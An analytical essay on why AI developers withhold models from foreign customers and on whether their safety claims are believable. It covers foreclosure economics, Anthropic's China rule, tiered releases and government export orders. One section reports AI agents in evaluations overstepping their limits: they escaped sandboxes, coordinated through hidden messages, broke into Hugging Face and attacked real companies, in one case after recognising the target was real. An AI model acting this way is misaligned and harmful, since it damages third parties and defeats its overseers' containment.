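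The empirical support for the theory is moderate. Rey and Tirole report an experiment in which Martin and colleagues (2001) had people play the supplier and the two buyers. Output stayed near the monopoly level when offers were public or the supplier owned a buyer, but was often higher when offers were secret. Among field studies, Chipty (2001) found that cable operators that owned channels excluded rival ones. But a study of US Steel's move into iron ore in 1905–06 concluded that the company's largest customers, the railroads, had benefited, which suggests that efficiency was the motive. Another economist disputes this. I conclude only that the theory identifies a real incentive, and that knowing whether a given company acted on it requires further evidence.

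### An illustration with four quantities

A simple rule brings these considerations together for a developer deciding whether to serve a foreign customer. Let m be the margin on the sale and d the profit that the developer would lose because the customer competes with it. Let h be the harm from the customer's use that would fall on the developer itself, such as lawsuits or a public scandal. Finally, let a be the chance that the customer gets an equal product elsewhere. The developer withholds if

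m < (1 − a)(d + h).

The factor (1 − a) is there because a refusal achieves nothing if the customer gets the same thing from someone else. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Developer | m | d | h | a | (1 − a)(d + h) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sells the model | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Sells |
| Also uses the model | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 | Withholds |
| Also uses the model, and a substitute is likely | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | Sells |

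With these numbers, the developer that uses its own model withholds it as long as a is below one third. Self-use therefore makes restraint believable only until a good enough substitute appears. Hart and Tirole similarly find that when a second supplier exists, the integrated firm no longer shuts out the outside buyer. It sells that buyer as much as the second supplier would have, at a slightly lower price.

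The rule is crude. It assumes that h disappears when a substitute exists, but if criminals attack a hospital with a developer's model, the public will blame that developer even if the criminals could have used another model. Counting h in full would not make the developer hold back in the last row, since 25 + 10 is still less than 40, but it would if h were 20. The rule also leaves out harm to other people, which a conscientious developer would consider but a purely commercial one would ignore.

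The value of d is large when the customer is a competing AI developer and close to zero when it is a hospital. On a strict reading, then, self-use explains why a developer would refuse Alibaba but not why it would refuse a hospital in Brazil. However, identity checks are weak. If competitors can enter through thousands of false accounts, a developer that puts a model on general sale will serve some of them too, so part of d comes from the decision to sell at all.

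### Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership

Anthropic's terms already barred use of its services in China when the company tightened them on 4 September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported jurisdiction such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a jurisdiction. No law required the new rule. Semafor called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, although Anthropic's earlier terms already barred use there.

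The announcement gives reasons of both kinds. Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary abroad might pass on what it builds with Claude. Anthropic also wrote that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI development and compete with American and allied technology companies. In the rule above, the first reason concerns harm, only some of which would fall on Anthropic, and the second is d, which Anthropic states openly.

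Anthropic says it gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The claim, quoted by NDTV, comes from *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which set out the company's record on national security. An executive had earlier put the effect in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Neither figure comes with a time period or an explanation of how it was calculated, and Amodei was writing to convince readers of his company's patriotism.

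Taken at face value, the $300 million was not trivial. It would have been about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to the listing documents cited in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It is less than 1% of the $33 billion that the company took in during the first nine months of 2026.

The margin was smaller than the revenue, perhaps much smaller. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Much of that spending went to developing models, so the company didn't necessarily lose money on each customer. But serving a customer takes computing power, and a developer that is short of it can turn a customer away and give the capacity to someone else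 or to its own researchers. If that lowers m in the last row of the table from 40 to 20, the developer withholds again, even when a substitute is likely.

In the same listing documents, Anthropic estimates that customers who were violating its terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, Mint reports. On nine months' revenue of $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times what the company says it gave up. The journalist infers that these customers probably included other AI developers training on Claude's answers, but the group may also include customers who broke the terms in many other ways. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the estimate, but a competitor judging its restraint would want to know how much of this money came from companies that the 2025 rule excludes.

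A developer's foreign revenue also matters, because it limits what the developer could lose by restricting foreign customers as a group. There is little public evidence on it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. IANS checked it for information on India and found subsidiaries and operations in Britain, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, but no specific disclosure on Indian customers. OpenAI filed confidentially on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), so outsiders can't see the figures in its filing.

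### What its competitors did with the same customers

Using its own models internally is not enough to make a developer refuse these customers. OpenAI and Google also use their models internally and compete with Chinese developers, but Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military.

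Google says it serves customers in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids them to distil its models. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. This fits the foreclosure theory rather well, since OpenAI sold to a Chinese-owned customer while the customer looked like an ordinary buyer and stopped when the customer appeared to be using the product to compete.

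Anthropic's conduct is harder to reconcile with the rule above. Once OpenAI and Google were serving these companies, a was high, and under that rule Anthropic should have gone back to selling. Within hours of the September announcement, the Chinese developer Zhipu was also offering Claude users a kit for moving to its own models, Tom's Hardware reported. Yet Anthropic kept its restriction. In June 2026 it told a Senate committee that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, so at least one excluded company apparently did not regard the available alternatives as equal to Claude.

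Anthropic may have held back because it expected to lose more to Chinese competitors than OpenAI did, or because it valued its standing in Washington. The lost sales may have cost it little because computing power was scarce. Or its leaders may believe what they wrote about authoritarian governments. An outsider can't tell how much each of these mattered, but a competitor asking whether Anthropic will hold back can still learn something from its record, because the company kept to a costly rule for over a year while others took the business. I would trust it to turn down a few hundred million dollars, but the record is only weak evidence that it would turn down a few billion.

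### Releasing a model in tiers

When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, it had no obvious competitor offering an equivalent model. Nearly every theory of its motives predicts that it would withhold the model at that point, so the initial decision is weak evidence of its resolve. Its actions as circumstances changed are better evidence.

Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing access to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, so foreign organisations could get access if they passed its vetting. On 9 June, the company launched Mythos 5 and, for the general public, Fable 5. In roughly two months, it had gone from withholding a whole model to selling one version widely while keeping tighter control of another.

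The government's June order interrupted this. According to Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos first, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. OpenAI confined GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request, then released it broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said that OpenAI needed no permission. But because an export order had just interrupted access to two of a competitor's models, OpenAI's consent is poor evidence of what it would have done without the request.

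OpenAI has since limited access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, while selling the rest of the model more widely. One would expect this from a developer whose customers can find good substitutes for most of what its model does, but only poor ones for a dangerous part of it. The developer gives up little revenue this way, so the restriction is easy to sustain, but it is also a weaker test of willingness to hold back than refusing a whole class of paying customers.

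Developers also say they will not go much further alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the listing documents as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On the same reading, Anthropic expects to lose to competitors if it does not use its models to build better ones. This makes d large and growing, since selling the best model to a competitor would speed up the competitor's research too. By the same logic, one should not expect Anthropic to restrain its own use.

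### How close the substitutes are

Everything so far depends on a, the chance that an equal product is available elsewhere. The estimate that Chinese models were about half a year behind in April 2026 concerns general ability. A customer that wants a particular capability may have to wait less or more time than that.

The best evidence on cyber capabilities is a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. The two government bodies gave Kimi K3 two kinds of task and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model.

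ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a piece of browser software, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41.

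The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the leading American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

Kimi K3 was therefore not a usable substitute in July if a customer wanted to write new attacks on browsers. It was usable, though poor, for breaking into a badly defended network, because an attacker can try again after failing. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give Kimi K3 about a 65% chance of at least one success. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, and anyone can now run it without asking Moonshot.

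Two things limit the comparison. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so a normal paying customer would have got less from them. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability also rests on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

The gap looked smaller outside cybersecurity. Hogue-Spears places Kimi K3 near the top on coding and agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself. A developer that withheld an ordinary coding model from foreign customers in the summer of 2026 would therefore have lost sales without denying those customers very much.

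### If China restricts its models too

Chinese developers supply the most important substitutes, and their government may soon restrict overseas access to them. Hogue-Spears reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China as already moving towards closed models for approved users, partly because it fears that the United States could use open models to attack Chinese networks.

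If this happened, American restraint would become easier to sustain. In the example, lowering *a* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the right-hand side from 30 to 48, and a developer with a margin of 40 goes back to withholding. Chinese developers would likewise lose less by holding back if American ones did too. Two suppliers can therefore sustain each other's restraint without trusting each other's motives. The arrangement is fragile, because a third supplier, or one defector, raises *a* for everybody.

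There are reasons to doubt that China will go through with it. Hogue-Spears thinks ending open-weight releases would be the hardest step, because they are China's most successful way of distributing its AI abroad, especially in poorer countries. Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, even though the reports were circulating by mid-July. A later restriction would therefore withhold only the improvements that future models make on Kimi K3.

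### Time gained and markets lost

Suppose that restraint does hold for some months. People disagree about whether those months are worth the customers they cost.

The case for denying access is that it gains time. This argument has substance in cybersecurity, because the Glasswing partners could use the time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may be finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a delay helps only to the extent that organisations fix vulnerabilities during it.

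Chatham House doubts that chip controls will give the United States much time, because smuggling undermines them and Chinese developers have adapted by making their models more efficient. It accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model at a far lower price than American ones. It recommends controlling several layers at once, including who may query a model and at what scale, because evading them all is harder. This evidence applies only partly to model access, since withholding chips slows companies that build AI, while withholding access mostly slows those who use it. Withholding access slows a builder only to the extent that the builder was learning from the model's answers.

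Jamison (2026) makes the opposing case in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, arguing that blocking legitimate foreign customers sends their demand to competitors. Once alternative suppliers exist, they tend to stay. China's sales of armed drones to governments that Washington had turned down are a precedent. Jamison thinks AI is especially prone to such losses because each additional user gives the developer more feedback and attracts more software built around its model.

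Chinese models have gained customers, but this does not establish what Jamison's argument requires. MacCarthy cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of many models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, although it is an American company and could have bought any American model on the market. Its choice suggests that Chinese models win business on price and convenience even where American models are available, so a count of their users overstates how much business American developers have lost because of restriction.

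Whether a developer gains by withholding depends mainly on whether the customer comes back. Suppose the table's numbers for the self-using developer are yearly amounts and a substitute appears after six months. By withholding until then, the developer avoids a loss of 30 and gives up a margin of 20, so it comes out 10 ahead if the customer returns as soon as it is allowed to buy. If the customer stays with the competitor for three months after that point, the developer breaks even. If the customer stays for a year, the developer is 30 worse off.

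I know of no good measurement of this for AI. Zhipu's migration kit suggests that customers can switch within days, and they could return just as easily. But the customers who stay are becoming very valuable. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. The Indian Express explains that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. At that rate, losing a small customer for a year could cost a developer much more than the customer's current bill.

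Jamison accepts denying access where a capability has clear military uses or the customer is an adversarial government, but he objects to refusing everyone else. Anthropic's ownership rule is therefore closer to what he would allow than the withholding of Mythos Preview was, which also kept the model from hospitals and banks in allied countries that were outside Project Glasswing.

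## Whether the reason is danger or advantage

When a developer uses a model that it withholds from customers, the customers may suspect that it wants the benefits for itself. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its new model Fable 5 would help outsiders with frontier AI research. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for the same research while promising to sabotage others who tried (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

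### The charge of hypocrisy, premise by premise

Howard's complaint is one version of a more general argument:

1. The developer claims that a capability is too dangerous for foreign customers.
2. The danger lies in what a holder can do with the capability, or fail to control.
3. The developer is itself a holder.
4. Restricting others without limiting its own use is therefore unjustified, or insincere.

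The first premise is often too broad. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's system card, but Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. By June, Anthropic was claiming only that certain kinds of help were too dangerous for customers it had not vetted, and it was selling the rest to almost anyone who would pay. The premise fits the US government's order of 12 June better, because it kept foreigners from both models entirely.

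The second premise combines two risks, misuse and loss of control. A developer can without contradiction trust its own staff more than strangers not to misuse a model, but good intentions don't show that the developer can contain the model.

Anthropic also cites a danger from the pace of AI development. It worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The charge of hypocrisy is hardest to answer here, because a developer that speeds up its research with its own model adds to the pace directly. It can reply that its better safeguards make each advance safer, but faster progress at one company also pressures others to keep up.

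The third premise is true. The developer often holds a more dangerous version of the model than its customers do, because it can run the model without the classifiers. Holding the model also creates a risk of theft. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that such states were prioritising this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

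The restriction may still be justified even if all three premises are true. As an invented example, suppose four companies hold a dangerous capability and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.8% per year. A careless fifth holder with a 10% risk would raise that to about 17%, which is a good reason to refuse that holder, whatever the first four do with the capability.

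But a fifth holder as careful as the others would raise the total by only 1.8 percentage points, to 9.6%. If that increase justifies refusing a careful foreign customer, it also counts against the developer's own use, because any of the four current holders could reduce the total by about as much by giving up the capability. The developer then needs another reason, such as that its own use brings unusually large benefits or that it can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Both may be true, but the developer has to argue for them.

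The remaining possibility is insincerity. A developer can be right about a danger it doesn't care about, so outsiders can learn something about its motives from its conduct, but very little about how dangerous the model is.

### Who holds the capability, and how well they guard it

The best reply to the charge is that how dangerous something is depends on who holds it. Few people think it hypocritical for a government laboratory to store a pathogen that it won't send to outsiders. But the laboratory's own staff must follow rules. Stix and colleagues reviewed how other industries handle dangerous products before they are sold, focusing on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. They found recurring requirements to assess risks, disclose safety-critical information, and limit who may use the product inside the organisation.

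They found that AI appeared to lack comparable governance of internal use in 2025. They recommended that developers test a model for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before staff use it. They also proposed tiers of internal access, a board to oversee internal deployment, and reports to selected government agencies. A developer with all these measures could make the laboratory's argument with some confidence. With good intentions alone, it could use the argument to answer the charge that it would misuse the model, but not the charge that it might lose control of it.

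The rejoinder is that several of the serious incidents of 2026 started in developers' own testing and not with customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces one of them to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than customers' models have. Its models had never solved 198 of those tasks. In July, agents stuck on the tasks left messages for one another in an internal software store, used flaws in the store to reach the internet, and looked for answers elsewhere. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They carried on because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

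OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

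This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

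In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of production data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

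Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs this many tests will still see some failures. Anthropic also acknowledged that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. Its ordinary customers therefore had a better-guarded product than its testers, which is awkward for a developer that defends itself as the safer holder.

The incidents do not show that developers are more dangerous than their customers. The law firm Lowenstein warned that two disclosures in nine days are not an industry pattern, although Axios reported that Meta has since disclosed something similar. There is no comparable count for customers, some of whom have certainly used models for real attacks. Developers also run these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so banning them would make releases riskier. The case for limiting developers'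 use of their own models is therefore stronger for a model that writes a company's production code than for one in a properly sealed test.

The incidents do weaken the claim that a developer can contain its models. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning.

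### What a restriction reveals about motive

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to judge how much an action shows about a developer's motives, by comparing how likely a safety-minded developer and an advantage-seeking one would each be to take it. If the two are about equally likely to take it, the action is almost no evidence of motive.

Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be safety-minded or advantage-seeking. A safety-minded developer would restrict a dangerous model 90% of the time. An advantage-seeking one would do so 80% of the time, because keeping the best model from competitors is profitable. If the developer restricts the model, the probability that it is safety-minded rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. All the percentages in the first two columns of this table are invented.

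| What the developer does | If safety-minded | If advantage-seeking | Belief that it is safety-minded, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts customers | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Pauses its own use | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Does not pause its own use | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Pauses after a public incident | 80% | 60% | 57% |

A pause in the developer's own use is much more informative than a restriction because the developer gives up something that an advantage-seeker particularly wants. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that shows intent because a supplier with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. With these numbers, it would take 14 independent restrictions to shift the outsider's view as much as a single pause.

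The last row matters most for the events of 2026. After a public disaster, even a cynical company will stop for a while to avoid lawsuits, regulation and another disaster, so stopping is weaker evidence of its motives.

The result also depends on the foreign official's initial belief. An official who is initially 20% confident that the developer is safety-minded would be only 22% confident after a restriction and 56% confident after an unforced pause. The calculation also treats the two motives as mutually exclusive, though most companies have both and their executives may disagree about the balance. It is still useful for ranking evidence, because a developer with both motives will also restrict its competitors whichever is stronger.

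### The limits on Fable 5

Fable 5's system card is 319 pages long. In one paragraph of the original version, reproduced by Willison (2026), the company disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.)

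Users were told when Fable 5 passed a cybersecurity or biology request to the weaker model. Fable 5 would still answer requests about AI development, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user, by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren describes the limits as aimed at users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology. This is slightly imprecise, because the limits depended on the subject of the request and would have affected an academic who studied training methods as well as a company that wanted to copy Claude. Anthropic had separate limits on distillation, the most direct way to copy a model, and those were visible from the start.

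After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the secrecy within two days. In a statement from its developer account, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and quicker to launch. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman, "we apologize for not getting the balance right". Anthropic apologized for the concealment but kept the restriction. Flagged requests now go visibly to the older model or, for developers using the API, are refused with a reason.

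Critics took the episode as evidence that safety was not the real motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a company whose real priority was safety would have used an open classifier for AI research, as Anthropic did for biology. When Anthropic then did so, he welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

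The evidence about Anthropic's motive is mixed. The company published its worry about accelerating other developers in February, four months before it had this product to protect. If it had been thinking only about competitors, it would probably also have hidden the limits on distillation, which threatens its sales most directly. But it headed one part of its system card "competitive use safeguards", and it let its own researchers use the model for the work it was obstructing elsewhere. The secrecy suggests poor judgment more clearly than it suggests either motive, because Anthropic's technical explanation for it could be true whether the company was worried about danger or seeking an advantage.

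*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also defends the restriction as legitimate even if part of the reason was competitive. That seems right, since a company has no general duty to supply tools to its rivals. But this defence doesn't settle whether a foreign customer should believe that the stated danger is real.

How Anthropic treats a developer with excellent safeguards could help show whether its reason for restricting access is danger or advantage. The company is setting up trusted access for vetted biologists who need capabilities that are restricted in Fable 5. If its concern is developers without adequate safeguards, it could vet AI developers in the same way and give the careful ones full access. If it refused to serve any of them, that would suggest the reason is advantage.

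Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the ban applies to careful and reckless competitors alike. The rule is evidently commercial, but it shouldn't count for much against the company, because a safety-minded developer with investors would probably write the same clause.

### The dropped pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic once had a stronger answer to the charge of hypocrisy. Its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

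The safety argument for the change is respectable. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may reach the dangerous capability first. But the argument is also very convenient for developers, because each can regard itself as the careful one, and a company in a close race will never meet the condition for pausing. The old pledge was valuable to outsiders mainly because keeping it would have required a large sacrifice. Without it, the developer asks the customers it denies to go without the capability, while its own restraint depends on its market position.

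Both companies stopped some of their own work that summer. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, lasting several weeks, in its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

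OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face attack and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Axios reported a two-week pause in training intended for new products in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed internet restrictions on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause covered work staff would have done with the models as well as the training of new ones. This was the closest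 either company came in 2026 to the second row of the table.

These pauses deserve some credit, since the companies gave up weeks of work in a race that both describe as extremely close. But each pause followed an incident, which puts them nearer to the last row. They were also short, or limited to certain kinds of work. Staff at Anthropic were using new unreleased models by the autumn, and METR found that the company's progress had sped up over the full year. The two companies' summer pauses also overlapped, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone.

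A pause before any accident, prompted only by a test result that outsiders could check, would be much better evidence. So would a rule against a developer using a model for its own research until it is ready to give vetted outsiders the same access. Neither company has adopted such a rule.

### The state as a user

Governments also restrict technology they want to use themselves. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk in March, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from defence contracts. The order barring foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed three months later.

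Froman compares the two episodes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* and concludes that the government criticised Anthropic for setting limits on use, then claimed the right to decide for itself which uses are too dangerous. A foreign official could reasonably say that the government rejected a supplier's limits on government use and then imposed much stricter ones on everyone else.

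The charge needs qualifying, though. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems at the time of the June order, so the government was not reserving these models for its armed forces. Danger and advantage are also harder to separate for a state than for a company. A model that can break into an enemy's networks is useful to the state that has it and dangerous in the enemy's hands for the same reason. A government can consistently want such a model for itself and deny it to adversaries, without pretending to be impartial.

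This defence covers China and Russia, but it does not explain why the order also shut out Canadians, Japanese and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Froman lists several competing explanations for the order. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Another is that outside researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and a third is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with the company. The second would make danger the reason and the third would make it punishment, and an outsider who saw only the order could not tell which was true.

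The courts disagreed about why the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, which is some evidence on how it treats the company. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the designation under one statute. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, that court found that the designation was not connected to Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety and attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term.

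The second statute does not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused a request during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also considered it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and the Pentagon has stopped using its products.

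The US government thus persuaded a court that depending on a supplier that may refuse is a security risk, even when the supplier means no harm. A foreign ministry that buys American models could use the same argument against the United States.

The dispute with the Pentagon is more favourable to Anthropic. The company refused a powerful customer at home, lost that customer's business, and spent months in court to keep two limits on how others could use its model. A developer seeking advantage would have been unlikely to do this, although the refusal may have won Anthropic some admiration from other customers and its own employees. The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic cares about misuse than anything it did to foreign competitors. However, it does not show whether the company would limit its own research, because the contract did not put that at stake.

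### How people react to hypocrisy

Experiments only partly support any hope among supplier governments that foreigners will overlook some inconsistency because all states are inconsistent. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (Chow and Levin, 2024) reports survey experiments on Americans that tested what happens when the United States criticises another country and that country replies that America has done the same.

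The reply lowered Americans' approval of their government's position and their support for punishing the other country. The effects were stronger when the American misdeed was recent and similar to the one being criticized, and they did not depend on which country replied. Counterarguments from the US government mostly failed to reverse them. A developer or state that is using the capability it restricts provides an example about as recent and similar as possible, so this kind of reply could weaken support for export restraint in the restricting country.

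Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) offer a plausible account of why people dislike hypocrites. Over five studies, *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* found that people take someone's condemnation of a misdeed as a sign that he doesn't commit it. They resent the hypocrite for this false impression and judge him more harshly than someone who simply lies about his conduct. But participants did not judge a hypocrite negatively when he admitted to the misdeed he condemned. Admitting to an unrelated misdeed did not have this effect.

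If this carries over to companies, a developer would do better to say openly that it uses what it withholds and profits from doing so. Anthropic did roughly that in September 2025, when it named competition among its reasons for cutting off Chinese-owned firms. With Fable 5, it disclosed the policy in the system card but hid from users when it was applying it, creating the sort of false impression that the participants resented. However, these studies concern people judging individuals, and Chow and Levin's concern Americans judging their own government. None of them shows how a foreign ministry decides whether to believe a claim of danger.

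Governments may care less about hypocrisy than about its practical consequences. According to Ferren, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the June order showed the danger of relying on American models. That is a complaint about dependence, and Carney could have made it even if he had fully believed the American account of the risk.

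## Whether foreign customers can rely on continued access

A Canadian hospital that used Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lost access at the same moment as a company that was secretly copying the model, even if the hospital had carefully followed Anthropic's terms. Conditions on access only work if customers believe that the supplier will cut them off for breaking the terms and that nobody will cut them off otherwise. A customer that expects to lose access either way has little reason to accept the conditions and good reason to spend its money on an alternative.

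### What the terms are worth to an honest customer

Suppose access to a model is worth 100 a year to a foreign company, and following the supplier's terms costs the company 30, mostly in uses it gives up. The company has a 5% chance of losing access during the year if it follows the terms and an 80% chance if it breaks them. For simplicity, assume that a cut-off destroys the whole year's value. Following the terms is then worth 95 − 30 = 65, and breaking them is worth 20. A weaker open model that nobody can withdraw is worth 50, so the company stays with the supplier and follows the terms.

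If there is also a 20% chance that the supplier's government cuts off all foreign customers regardless of their conduct, keeping the terms is worth 0.8 × 95 − 30 = 46. The company then switches to the open model, even though the supplier hasn't changed its behavior.

More generally, let b be the value of access and k the cost of keeping the terms. Let p and q be the supplier's chances of cutting off a customer that breaks the terms and one that keeps them, and let s be the chance of a blanket government order. The customer prefers keeping the terms to breaking them if

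(1 − s)(p − q)b > k.

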